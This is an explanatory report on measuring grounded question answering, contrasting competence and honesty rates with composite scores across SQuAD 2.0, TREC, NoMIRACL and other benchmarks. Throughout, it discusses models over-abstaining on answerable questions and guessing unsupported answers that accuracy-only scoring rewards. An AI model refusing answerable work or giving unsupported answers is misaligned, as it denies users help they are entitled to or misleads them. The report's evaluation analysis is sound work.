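# Measuring Grounded Question Answering with Two Rates: Correct Answers When Evidence Is Present, Abstention When It Is Absent

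## What a grounded question-answering test measures

In grounded question answering, a language model receives a question and a few passages, with the instruction to answer from those passages. It should give an answer if the passages support one, and otherwise say that they don't and stop. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which tests both behaviors. It adds 53,775 questions to an existing set about Wikipedia paragraphs, and these look much like the originals but have no answer in the paragraph.

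The usual way to build such a system is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A retriever, a kind of search engine, looks through a document collection for passages that bear on the question. A generator, the language model, then writes an answer from the question and the passages. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term. It used Wikipedia as the collection, cut into 21 million pieces of 100 words, and showed that swapping in newer documents updates what the system can answer without retraining. That matters because a model's own knowledge stops when its training stops, and never included a client's files or a shop's catalogue. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes RAG as the default way to adapt a model to knowledge of that kind. In the "agentic" systems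 it surveys, the model also decides what to search for and when to stop.

Whatever the search finds, the model ends up with some text in its input and either answers or declines. A grounded question-answering test measures that choice. It usually fixes the passages in advance because, as Tang and colleagues point out, a score for final answers alone can't distinguish a system that never found the right passage from one that found it and ignored it.

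Retrievers sometimes miss relevant passages. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026), a benchmark built on the wiki of the video game Minecraft, includes 700 questions that its document collection could answer. The standard retriever returned the passage each question was based on 91.0% of the time. In the remaining cases, the model may have had nothing it could properly answer from, even though the collection contained the answer.

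### One passage and two questions

A paragraph in SQuAD 2.0, from the article on the Endangered Species Act, lists older conservation laws, including the Migratory Bird Conservation Act of 1929, a 1937 treaty that banned the hunting of right and gray whales, and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940.

Anyone who has read the paragraph can say what the 1937 treaty prohibited. The test includes the question "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?", but the paragraph doesn't give the name.

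The paragraph is the *context*, the text supplied with a question. The question about the prohibition is an *evidence-present question*, since the context supports an answer to it, and the question about the name is an *evidence-absent question*. (Many papers use the terms "answerable" and "unanswerable".) The treaty did have a name, and a large model may well have learned it in training, but the question is still evidence-absent because the label depends only on whether the context supports an answer. Knowledge that a model acquires in training is called *parametric knowledge*, after the parameters that store it. Evaluators disagree about whether a correct answer from parametric knowledge should count as a failure.

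The question about the name is harder than it looks because the paragraph contains a decoy, "Bald Eagle Protection Act", which names a legal measure from about the right period. Rajpurkar and colleagues asked their question writers to make sure that every evidence-absent question had a plausible wrong answer like this nearby. For both people and machines, roughly half of the wrong answers to these questions matched the decoy exactly.

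Retrieval causes the same problem by accident, because retrievers search for text on the topic, which may not contain the answer. *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a user who asks who won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature and a search that returns reports about the 2021 prize. A *near-miss passage* is one that, like these reports, is on the topic but doesn't contain the answer.

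### Five outcomes

A system can answer an evidence-present question correctly (the treaty banned hunting right and gray whales), answer it wrongly (it protected bald eagles), or abstain (the answer isn't in the passage). When the evidence is absent, it can only answer or abstain, and no answer counts as correct because the context contains nothing to support one. *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) lays out the same five outcomes for Abstain-QA, a multiple-choice test that offers "I Don't Know/None of the Above" as an option for every question.

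In this report, *abstention* means only declining to answer because the context does not support an answer. Much of the literature uses the word more broadly. The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines it as refusal to answer a query, which includes refusing because the request is dangerous or asks for a personal opinion.

Some real responses don't fit any of the five cells. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël et al., 2026) uses an extra label, "unusable", for empty or garbled responses, and 1.9% of the responses in DeclineCraft hit the length limit before reaching a final answer. The following invented example leaves out such responses. Suppose that two systems take the same test of 1,000 questions, 800 with evidence in the context and 200 without.

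| Outcome | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence present (800): correct answer | 640 | 580 |
| Evidence present (800): wrong answer | 80 | 40 |
| Evidence present (800): abstention | 80 | 180 |
| Evidence absent (200): abstention | 120 | 180 |
| Evidence absent (200): answer | 80 | 20 |

Each of the two duties gets a rate of its own:

- Competence rate = correct answers ÷ all evidence-present questions
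- Honesty rate = abstentions on evidence-absent questions ÷ all evidence-absent questions

System A has a competence rate of 640/800, or 80%, and an honesty rate of 120/200, or 60%. System B has a competence rate of 580/800, or 72.5%, and an honesty rate of 180/200, or 90%. Wrong answers and needless abstentions lower the competence rate equally, because the denominator counts every question with evidence present, including those the system declined to answer. Other denominators would give different figures.

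### The same 76%

Most people comparing two systems want one number, and the obvious one is the share of all 1,000 questions that each system handled properly. System A answered 640 correctly and rightly declined 120, while System B answered 580 correctly and rightly declined 180, so each handled 760 properly and scores 76%.

The systems tie because of the mix of questions in the test. Four questions in five have evidence, so the pooled score equals 0.8 times the competence rate plus 0.2 times the honesty rate. System A's 7.5-point lead on competence therefore adds 6 points to its pooled score, the same amount that System B gains from its 30-point lead on honesty.

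Systems A and B each mishandled 240 questions, but in noticeably different ways. System A gave 160 answers it should not have given, 80 of them wrong and 80 unsupported, and abstained needlessly 80 times. System B gave 60 answers it should not have given and abstained needlessly 180 times. How much this difference matters depends on the setting. One sample question from Franzone and colleagues is about the sentence a court imposed on the accused, and the retrieved passages are insufficient to answer it. It is acceptable to respond that the context is insufficient and unacceptable to respond with five years' imprisonment. A law firm would presumably accept many needless abstentions to avoid a few answers like that, while a shop that answers questions about its own catalogue might well choose System A.

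The pooled score at least gives credit for abstaining, which many benchmarks don't. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) objects that on a test which marks only correct answers, a model that invents a drug dose and a model that admits it has no reliable information both get zero. Crediting abstention fixes this but lets a program earn points without answering anything, as was visible on SQuAD 2.0 from the start. Of its 8,862 test questions, 4,332 have no answer in the paragraph, so a program that abstained every time scored 48.9 out of 100 on F1, a measure that gives part credit for overlapping words. The best model that Rajpurkar and colleagues tried scored 66.3. From the pooled scores alone, the first program might look like a mediocre reader, but its competence rate is 0% and its honesty rate is 100%.

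### What other people call the two rates

"Competence rate" and "honesty rate" are descriptive labels, short for competence when the evidence is present and honesty when it is absent. The field has no standard names for these rates. The scoring script for SQuAD 2.0, which Hugging Face's *Metric Card for SQuAD v2* documents, prints a pooled score and separate scores under the prefixes HasAns and NoAns. Chen and colleagues call the ability to decline "negative rejection" and measure it with a rejection rate. Thakur, Bonifacio and colleagues (2023), in *Knowing When You Don't Know*, count failures instead of successes on NoMIRACL, their dataset of questions in 18 languages.

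| Name in use | Benchmark | Nearest equivalent here |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable accuracy | Abstain-QA | Competence rate |
| Unanswerable accuracy | Abstain-QA | Honesty rate |
| HasAns exact match | SQuAD 2.0 | Competence rate |
| NoAns exact match | SQuAD 2.0 | Honesty rate |
| Rejection rate | RGB (Chen and colleagues) | Honesty rate |
| Hallucination rate | NoMIRACL | One minus the honesty rate |
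| Error rate | NoMIRACL | Share of evidence-present questions on which the system abstains |
| Correct Abstention Rate | DeclineCraft | Honesty rate, with a difference |

Some of these are easy to misread. A hallucination rate is the complement of the honesty rate, so System A's honesty rate of 60% would appear as a hallucination rate of 40%. A plainer name for that figure is the *false-answer rate*. The error rate on NoMIRACL counts only needless abstentions, so it is not the complement of competence, despite its name. The test asks the model only whether the passages contain an answer, and the model replies either that they do or that it doesn't know, so it can't give a wrong answer. System A's error rate would be 80/800, or 10%, although it failed on 20% of its evidence-present questions.

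Unlike a strictly grounded test, DeclineCraft lets a model use its parametric knowledge as well as the retrieved passages. Its 300 unanswerable questions are therefore about features that appeared on the Minecraft wiki after the cut-off date of the document collection, and it checks whether the models could have learned about those features in training. A correct abstention in DeclineCraft means that neither source held the answer, whereas in a strictly grounded test it means only that the answer was missing from the context.

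### "Honesty" and "red line"

Both terms mean more elsewhere than they do here. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) defines lying as stating something that differs from what the model believes, and it assesses separately whether the belief is accurate. The honesty rate measures only how often a system abstains when the evidence is absent, regardless of what it believes. A system that abstains out of blanket caution therefore gets the same credit as one that reads the passage closely and finds no answer. Whether this should be called honesty is debatable.

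*Alignment for Honesty* (2023) comes closer, since it treats honesty as a model's readiness to acknowledge its limits and hold back. Its honesty score, though, averages two parts, one for declining when the model should and one for not being overcautious. A model that declined every question would score 100% on the first part, 0% on the second, and 50% overall, but its honesty rate would be 100%. Overcaution lowers only the competence rate, so the honesty rate means little when quoted alone.

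"Red line" is usually a term from AI governance. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, uses it for non-negotiable prohibitions, such as a ban on AI systems that impersonate human beings. Here it has a narrower meaning, a non-negotiable minimum that a system must meet on one rate, whatever it scores on the other. If a buyer sets a red line of 85% on the honesty rate, System A fails, and would still fail if its competence rate rose to 100%. A red line of 75% on the competence rate would rule out System B, whatever its honesty rate.

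Companies already make release decisions on this pattern. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte et al., 2026) describes a tool that an Italian consulting firm uses to decide whether a new version of a client's RAG system may go live. Most failed checks send the version to a human reviewer. A few checks are critical, including those for leaked personal data and missing source passages, and one failed case on any of them blocks the release regardless of the other results. A red line on a rate is more lenient because it allows a stated share of failures. With 200 evidence-absent questions, a system can give 30 unsupported answers and still meet an honesty line of 85%.

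## The case for one combined score

System A leads on competence and System B on honesty, so a buyer can't choose between them without deciding how much competence a point of honesty is worth. A *composite score* is one number that combines results on evidence-present and evidence-absent questions. Whoever picks its formula makes that decision once for every system, ideally before seeing any results. People who run leaderboards need such a number to rank systems, and developers need one to pick the best of many training runs.

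A combined score also keeps a system from scoring well by always answering or always abstaining. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) observe in *Lost in Contrast* that accuracy alone rewards forced answers, while abstention rate alone rewards abstaining on everything. They study models that answer questions about photographs, some of which don't show what the question is about. Their main score, "decision utility", gives credit for a correct answer or a justified abstention and nothing for any other response. It is essentially the pooled score on which Systems A and B tied at 76%.

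Counting only correct answers can make a worse system look better. In *CRAG*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo on factual questions, first from memory and then with web pages and structured data. Retrieval raised correct answers from 33.5% to 43.6%, but it also raised wrong answers from 13.5% to 30.1%. They attributed the increase in wrong answers to irrelevant search results. Their own score, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, fell from 20.0 to 13.4.

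### What each formula charges for an error

Every composite score gives a weight to each kind of error, even if the evaluator doesn't state the weights. The table gives five composite scores for Systems A and B, and for a program that abstains on all 1,000 questions. In the last two rows, any answer to an evidence-absent question counts as wrong.

| Score | Formula | System A | System B | Always abstaining |
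|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled accuracy | (correct answers + abstentions on evidence-absent questions) ÷ all questions | 76% | 76% | 20% |
| Balanced accuracy | (competence rate + honesty rate) ÷ 2 | 70% | 81.25% | 50% |
| Harmonic mean | 2 × competence × honesty ÷ (competence + honesty) | 68.6% | 80.3% | 0% |
| Points (+1, 0, −1) | (correct − wrong) ÷ all questions | 48% | 52% | 0% |
| c@1 | (correct + abstentions × correct ÷ all questions) ÷ all questions | 76.8% | 78.9% | 0% |

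Pooled accuracy counts wrong answers, unsupported answers and needless abstentions equally, so the systems tie because each made 240 errors. Balanced accuracy averages the two rates. Since there are a quarter as many evidence-absent questions as evidence-present ones, an unsupported answer lowers the score four times as much as an error on an evidence-present question. This weighting comes from the group sizes and doesn't require a judgment that unsupported answers are four times worse.

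The harmonic mean penalizes a large gap between the two rates more than balanced accuracy does. Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, use it as their primary score on a test of visual questions because they want to penalize any method that improves one rate by sharply lowering the other. In one of their comparisons, a model with no special prompt answered 37.5% of the answerable questions correctly and abstained on 33.2% of the unanswerable ones. With a prompt that encouraged abstention, it answered 6.1% correctly and abstained on 93.8%. Adding the prompt raises the model's balanced accuracy from 35.4% to 50.0% but lowers its harmonic mean from 35.2% to 11.5%.

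The drawback of the harmonic mean is that the relative weight it gives to honesty and competence changes with a system's scores. For System A, a small gain in honesty raises the combined score about 1.8 times as much as an equal gain in competence. For System B, which is already strong on honesty, the ratio is only about 0.65. An evaluator who adopts this formula favors balance without specifying how much an unsupported answer should count against a system.

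Hasanov and colleagues use a stricter score, dual accuracy, on another test that pairs each answerable question with a matching unanswerable one. A pair counts only if the model answers the first question correctly and abstains on the second. A model can't score higher than the lower of its two rates, and a model that always abstains scores zero. Most tests don't have such pairs, so dual accuracy can't be computed on them.

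The points scheme looks like the most explicit of the five, but its scoring is odd when some questions have no supported answer. On an evidence-present question, a needless abstention scores one point less than a correct answer, and a wrong answer scores two points less because it also incurs a one-point penalty. On an evidence-absent question, the best available score is zero, so an unsupported answer loses only the one-point penalty. Inventing a name for the 1937 treaty therefore loses no more points than declining to say what the treaty banned, which is probably not what most evaluators who adopt the scheme intend.

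Peñas and Rodrigo (2011), in *A Simple Measure to Assess Non-response*, object to the same scheme on other grounds. When scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the scheme gives each unanswered question half a point, as if the system would have got half of them right, and they question the choice of half. Their measure, c@1, replaces the half with the system's accuracy over the whole test. They compare two systems from a 2009 competition with 500 questions. The first got 237 right and left 107 unanswered, while the second got 236 right and answered everything. Both have a plain accuracy of 0.47, but c@1 gives the first system 0.58 and the second 0.47.

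That works for the exams Peñas and Rodrigo had in mind, where every question has a correct answer and declining is at best neutral. In a grounded test, some questions lack evidence, and abstaining on those is correct. Yet System A earns 0.64 of a point for each of its 200 abstentions and System B earns 0.58 for each of its 360, whether or not the evidence was there. The reliability score in *KARL* (2026), which presents a method for training models to abstain when unsure, also uses weights that depend on the behavior of the system under test. Wrong answers count more heavily when the model answers more often, and the total of correct answers counts more when it abstains more often.

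### SQuAD 2.0 and the program that never answers

SQuAD 2.0 uses the pooled score, and its construction explains why a program that never answers did so well on it. Rajpurkar and colleagues hired crowdworkers, gave each a whole Wikipedia article, and asked for up to five questions per paragraph that the paragraph couldn't answer. The workers saw the existing questions about the same paragraph, so that their own would look similar. Rajpurkar and colleagues then threw out the questions of anyone who had written 25 or fewer on an article, to remove people who had trouble understanding the task and quit early. (Some errors survived: of 100 questions they checked by hand, 7% did have an answer in the paragraph.)

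SQuAD 2.0 combines new evidence-absent questions with the answerable questions from SQuAD 1.1. In the training set, a third of the questions are evidence-absent (43,498 of 130,319). The test set leaves out articles that had no evidence-absent questions, so almost half of its questions are evidence-absent (4,332 of 8,862).

The benchmark reports two averages over all questions, F1 and the stricter exact match, which gives a point only when an answer matches a reference answer word for word. On an evidence-absent question, both give 1 for abstaining and 0 for anything else. A program that always abstains therefore scores 48.9% on the test set and would have scored 33.4% on the training set. Its behavior is the same on both, and the scores differ only because those are the percentages of evidence-absent questions in each set.

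The score also affected how readily the systems answered. The models that Rajpurkar and colleagues tried estimate the probability that a question has no answer, and abstain when that probability passes a cut-off. The cut-off sets the model's *answering threshold*, which is in effect how confident it must be before it answers. For each model, they chose the cut-off that gave the highest F1 on a development set, which was also about half evidence-absent. This did slightly better than taking each model's most likely output, which they suggest may be because the training set had a different proportion of evidence-absent questions. Tuning the same model on a test with few such questions would presumably have made it answer more readily.

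### How the question mix changes the winner

The *question mix* is the proportion of evidence-present to evidence-absent questions, in a test or in use. The table shows how the pooled accuracy of Systems A and B changes with the mix if each system's rates stay fixed.

| Evidence-present share | System A | System B | Always abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 81.25% | 50% |
| 80% | 76% | 76% | 20% |
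| 95% | 79% | 73.4% | 5% |

System B wins by 11 points on the first test and loses by almost 6 on the last, though neither system has changed. The points scheme also reverses the ranking, but not until about 92% of the questions have evidence. Balanced accuracy and the harmonic mean stay the same because each is calculated from the two rates, and neither rate depends on how many questions of the other kind are in the test.

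This happens with real models too. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, tested systems on 1,200 evidence-present and 251 evidence-absent questions from QASPER, a set of questions about research papers. The small model Qwen3-4B answered 78.8% of the evidence-present questions correctly and declined 42.2% of the evidence-absent ones. DeepSeek-chat's rates were 69.3% and 72.1%. Qwen3-4B therefore has higher pooled accuracy, 72.5% to 69.8%, but lower balanced accuracy, 60.5% to 69.6% as printed (DeepSeek-chat's two rates average 70.7%, which widens the gap).

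Zhao and colleagues report pooled accuracy because they want a figure for the real-world distribution of questions. But in their setup, a question counts as evidence-present only if the retriever found the right passages. A better retriever would therefore change the relative weights of answering and abstaining in the score, even if users asked the same questions. With the same retriever, 83% of questions were evidence-present on QASPER and 59% on their other test, HotpotQA.

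Evidence-absent questions barely affect the pooled score when they are rare enough. In *SanSi*, Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) tested models that choose from a list of options and give a probability for each. Only 382 of their 10,027 test items (3.8%) lack the evidence needed to answer. A model counts as right on such an item if it doesn't put high probability on any one option. Failing all 382 would lower a model's score by at most 3.8 points, and when Gan and colleagues dropped these items from the accuracy score, none of their comparisons changed.

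On a separate selection of 786 items, they also measured how often a model is more confident about an item that includes the key evidence than about one that lacks it. Two of their models have nearly the same overall accuracy, 58.4% and 58.6%, but score 76.5% and 83.7% on this measure. Overall accuracy doesn't show that one model is noticeably better at spotting missing evidence.

### Stating the penalty for a wrong answer

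A benchmark can make these weights less arbitrary by choosing them deliberately and stating them. In CRAG, human graders give 1 for a perfect answer, 0.5 for an acceptable one with minor errors, 0 for a missing answer and −1 for a wrong one, and the score is the average. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, use a similar rule for 6,000 questions that models must answer from parametric knowledge, with no context. Their index subtracts the number of incorrect answers from the number of correct ones, divides by the number of questions and multiplies by 100, so it runs from −100 to 100. The same formula gives System A 48 and System B 52.

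At launch, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8. Two other models answered more questions correctly, 39% compared with 36%, but they also gave far more wrong answers. A model that abstained on all 6,000 questions would have scored 0 and placed fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation but reply that it rarely matters in practice, since even the model that abstained most attempted 42% of the questions. The ranking is also reasonable if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, because a model that gives more wrong answers than right ones is then worse than no model.

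The harder problem is the −1 itself. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that the instructions for each question should state the penalty. The evaluator picks a confidence target *t* and tells the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, since a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. (For 0.75 the preprint prints 2, but the formula gives 3.)

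They argue that stating the penalty is fairer, as when an exam tells students in advance how it marks wrong answers. They also argue that current scoring rewards guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers right or wrong and give nothing for "I don't know", so guessing always improves a model's expected score. They say retrieval doesn't remove the problem, because a model still gains by guessing whenever its search doesn't find the answer. They therefore want stated penalties in the mainstream benchmarks rather than in another specialist test of hallucination.

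In a follow-up in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to four frontier models. They asked the models 4,326 factual questions with stated penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for wrong answers, expressing each penalty in the prompt as an equivalent reward for abstaining. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, which is worse than a program that always abstained would have done.

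They also tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary marking, the safeguard reduced errors but lowered accuracy, so a developer trying to maximize accuracy would have dropped it. With stated penalties, it improved every model's score at every penalty. (At a penalty of zero, where abstaining makes no sense, the model chose the better of its two answers instead.) This is probably the best evidence that a composite score can lead developers to better choices, although the questions again came without passages to read.

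Systems A and B show how much depends on the penalty. If neither changes its behavior, their scores per 100 questions are as follows.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 58 |
| 1 | 48 | 52 |
| 3 | 16 | 40 |
| 9 | −80 | 4 |

Their ranking reverses at a penalty of 0.6. By the same arithmetic, retrieval raises GPT-4 Turbo's score on CRAG if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.6 of the credit for a right one, and lowers it if the penalty is larger.

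### Fix the weights and publish them

Defenders of a single score can sensibly reply to most of these objections that the evaluator should choose the mix of questions and the penalties to suit the intended use, fix them before the test, and publish them. A ranking that changes with the weights is then informative, because the systems suit different uses. Yang and colleagues publish two rankings of five commercial systems, one that weights questions equally and one that weights each type of question by how often it occurs in real traffic. ChatGPT Plus ranks third with equal weights and last with traffic weights. Someone who knows their traffic can tell which ranking to use.

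We don't always need to agree on the exact penalty for a wrong answer, because the ranking of methods can stay the same across a wide range of penalties. Zhang and colleagues rescored their results with no credit for abstaining and a penalty of 1, 10 or 100 for each wrong answer. On a set of real photographs and questions from blind users, both of their methods scored higher than the method they set out to improve, for all nine models and at every penalty.

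Stanford AIMS Lab's *AbstentionBench* page combines its measures less carefully. It ranks 23 models by the mean of three measures of abstention (precision, recall and F1), even though F1 is computed from the other two. None of the three depends on whether the answers are correct, so a model that abstained exactly when it should would rank first even if every answer it gave was wrong.

Even a careful evaluator may not know the right weights. Kalai and colleagues concede in their 2025 paper that penalties should ideally reflect real harms, but that this is impractical because harms differ by problem, application and user group. They settle for explicit penalties, even if these are "somewhat arbitrary or even random". Their *Nature* article contrasts a made-up expansion of an acronym with a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. A building manager's assistant might get both questions, and no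 single penalty suits both. The mix of questions with and without evidence is also uncertain, since it shifts whenever someone updates the retriever or the document collection.

Better weights also can't restore the information lost in averaging. A system with a competence rate of 60% and an honesty rate of 80% has the same balanced accuracy and harmonic mean as System A, whose rates are reversed. The first system needs to read better and System A needs to abstain more, but their developers couldn't tell this from the score.

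Publishing the weights also doesn't stop a gain on one duty from offsetting a loss on the other. At the 80/20 mix, System A's honesty rate could fall from 60% to 20% while its competence rate rose from 80% to 90%, and its pooled score would still be 76%. It would answer 160 of the 200 evidence-absent questions instead of 80.

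## Two rates with separate denominators

A pooled score can hide that a system got better at answering correctly by getting worse at abstaining, or the reverse. Reporting the two rates side by side shows this trade-off and leaves the buyer to weigh one against the other. However, the two rates don't identify an overall winner when each system leads on one, as Systems A and B do.

Separate rates also show developers where a change had its effect. In *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Peng, Choubey and colleagues (2024) built RAG systems from different retrievers, prompts and language models. They scored each system on questions its documents could answer and on requests it should turn down, including vague and dangerous requests as well as evidence-absent questions. Replacing GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved correctness on the answerable questions by 0.4%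 and acceptable handling of the other requests by 10.4%. They also compute a joint score with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, which they advise users to change. The joint score alone would show that the new model helped, but not that it was hardly any better at answering.

### Why the question mix drops out

Because each rate has its own denominator, changing the mix of questions does not by itself change either rate. If the evaluator added 600 evidence-absent questions similar to the 200 already in the invented test, System A should abstain on about 480 of the 800, and its honesty rate would still be about 60%.

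A buyer can therefore compute a pooled score for their own traffic by weighting the two rates according to the shares of questions with and without evidence.

Medicine has long evaluated diagnostic tests in the same way, with two rates that have separate denominators. Sensitivity is the share of ill people who test positive, and specificity is the share of healthy people who test negative. Doctors can therefore apply both rates, measured at a clinic where the disease is common, to one where it is rare, provided the patients are otherwise alike.

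In question answering too, the rates hold steady when only the proportion of evidence-absent questions changes. If a new retriever returns near-miss passages where the old one returned obviously irrelevant ones, the honesty rate may well drop even though the proportion is the same.

Separate denominators also let an evaluator choose the size of each group. Evidence-absent questions may be rare in real traffic, so a test that copied the traffic might contain too few to measure the honesty rate reliably. The evaluator can add more of them without distorting the competence rate.

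### NIL answers at TREC

The practice is older than language models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), where research groups test their search systems on shared tasks. In the question-answering task, systems looked for short answers in a large document collection. According to NIST's *Proceedings* (2001), that year's organizers stopped guaranteeing that every question had an answer in the collection, and a system could return "NIL" to indicate that there was none. Of the 500 questions, 49 had no known answer, meaning that neither the human assessor nor any system had found one.

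NIL answers can be scored by recall and by precision. Voorhees, in *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track*, defines NIL recall as the number of correct NILs divided by the number of questions for which NIL was correct. NIL recall is the honesty rate with a whole news archive as the context. NIL precision divides the same number of correct NILs by the number of times the system returned NIL. The three most accurate systems on short factual questions differed widely in NIL recall and precision.

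| System (2004) | Accuracy | NIL precision | NIL recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language Computer Corporation | 77.0% | 85.7% | 54.5% |
| University of Wales, Bangor | 64.3% | 24.7% | 86.4% |
| National University of Singapore | 62.6% | 33.3% | 27.3% |

NIL was the right response to 22 of the 230 questions, which is enough to work out the counts. The Language Computer system returned NIL 14 times and was right 12 times. The Bangor system returned it 77 times and was right 19 times, so it returned NIL for nearly all the questions without an answer but also for 58 of the 208 that had one. On those 208 it gave 129 correct answers, fewer than the Singapore system's 138, so it came second on accuracy only because of its correct NILs.

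Accuracy over all questions remained the main score. Twenty-two questions are too few to measure NIL recall precisely, since each one changes it by 4.5 points. IBM's system never returned NIL, so its NIL recall was zero and its NIL precision was undefined.

### NoMIRACL and its opposite failures

In 2023, Chen and colleagues also measured how often language models decline to answer when the evidence is absent, which they called the rejection rate, using questions in English and Chinese. NoMIRACL, an 18-language dataset from the same year, uses one rate for questions where the evidence is absent and another for questions where it is present.

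To build it, Thakur and colleagues hired 31 native speakers. An annotator read the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article in their language and wrote a question prompted by the text. A retriever then fetched up to ten passages from that language's Wikipedia, and annotators judged whether each was relevant. Questions with at least one relevant passage went into the relevant subset, and the rest went into the non-relevant subset. One of these was what the AC button on a calculator stands for. The retriever found the article on calculators, which doesn't explain the button. The dataset holds about 56,000 questions.

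The model replies only "Yes, answer is present" or "I don't know". A "yes" is a positive, which is true (TP) if a relevant passage is there and false (FP) if not. An "I don't know" is a negative, true (TN) when no passage is relevant and false (FN) when one is. The two rates are then:

- Hallucination rate = FP ÷ (FP + TN)
- Error rate = FN ÷ (FN + TP)

To save money, Thakur and colleagues tested at most 250 questions per language from each subset. That limit would have affected a pooled score, but it does not affect either of the separate rates.

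The models they tested, now two or three years old, made opposite kinds of errors. Llama 2 and Orca 2 had hallucination rates above 88%. In English, the largest Llama 2 replied that an answer was present for all of the relevant questions and 97.6% of the non-relevant ones, so its 0% error rate on the relevant questions reflected no ability to tell them apart. Mixtral had the lowest average hallucination rate, 17.4%, but missed the answer in more than 40% of the relevant questions. Thakur and colleagues considered GPT-4 the best compromise, despite its hallucination rate of 35.5%.

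Aya-101, a model trained on 101 languages, did badly on both, with an error rate of 62.5%. It often ignored the required format and answered from memory, which may explain part of the error rate. It did this on 42% of the relevant questions in English.

Hallucination rates vary with the kind of evidence-absent question, as the results by language show. GPT-3.5's rate was 25.2% in Swahili and 95.2% in Bengali. Across models, the rates were lowest in Swahili and Yoruba. Thakur and colleagues suggest that a small Wikipedia has fewer passages close to the question, so the retriever returns text that is easier to reject. An honesty rate measured on easy passages wouldn't carry over to hard ones, whatever the mix of evidence-present and evidence-absent questions.

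They also tried to improve two small models, by changing the prompt and by fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of the task.

| Model and change | Hallucination rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, original prompt | 40.0% | 25.5% |
| Mistral-7B, instructions repeated at the end | 55.9% | 10.3% |
| Mistral-7B, explanation before the reply | 30.3% | 33.8% |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 44.3% | 46.1% |
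| Llama-3-8B, original prompt | 26.8% | 45.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 44.7% | 34.7% |

Each new prompt improved one rate and worsened the other, so whether it was worth adopting depends on which failure costs more. Fine-tuning Mistral-7B worsened both, and no choice of weights could make that an improvement. (The fine-tuned Llama-3-8B behaved strangely in some languages. In Arabic it always replied "yes", while in Bengali it relied heavily on "I don't know".)

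Current models still differ widely in how readily they abstain. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from Arctic research papers, but not the papers themselves. Each question had two versions, one with the right option and one with a wrong option in its place, and both let the model abstain. With the right option present, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained and ChatGPT Astra abstained 63.0% of the time. Removing the right option raised Astra's abstention rate by 11.1 points, to about 74%, while the average rise across the eight models was only 5 points. Astra abstains on most questions whether or not the right option is present, so the 74% alone would overstate how well it notices that the answer is missing.

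### One test, nine percentages

Dividing by evidence-present and evidence-absent questions is only one option. Wen and colleagues' survey of abstention research defines eleven measures from the same five outcomes, several with similar names. The table applies the commonly used denominators to Systems A and B, and includes two rates used in the rest of the argument. The *over-abstention rate* is the share of evidence-present questions on which a system abstains. *Extraction accuracy* is the share of a system's answers to evidence-present questions that are correct.

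| Out of | Share that are | System A | System B | Names in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence-present questions | Answered correctly | 640/800 = 80% | 580/800 = 72.5% | Competence rate, answerable accuracy |
| Evidence-present questions | Declined | 80/800 = 10% | 180/800 = 22.5% | Over-abstention rate, over-conservativeness |
| Evidence-present questions that the system answered | Answered correctly | 640/720 = 88.9% | 580/620 = 93.5% | Extraction accuracy |
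| Evidence-absent questions | Declined | 120/200 = 60% | 180/200 = 90% | Honesty rate, NIL recall |
| All answers given | Correct | 640/800 = 80% | 580/640 = 90.6% | Precision, reliable accuracy |
| All abstentions | Justified | 120/200 = 60% | 180/360 = 50% | NIL precision, abstention precision |
| Justified abstentions plus wrong and unsupported answers | Justified abstentions | 120/280 = 42.9% | 180/240 = 75% | Abstention recall |
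| All responses except correct answers | Wrong or unsupported answers | 160/360 = 44.4% | 60/420 = 14.3% | Hallucination rate |
| All questions | Wrong or unsupported answers | 160/1,000 = 16% | 60/1,000 = 6% | Hallucination rate |

System A scores 80% in two rows and 60% in two others by coincidence. It declined 80 questions that it should have answered and answered 80 that it should have declined. The number of questions it answered therefore equals the number with evidence present, 800, although the two sets of questions differ.

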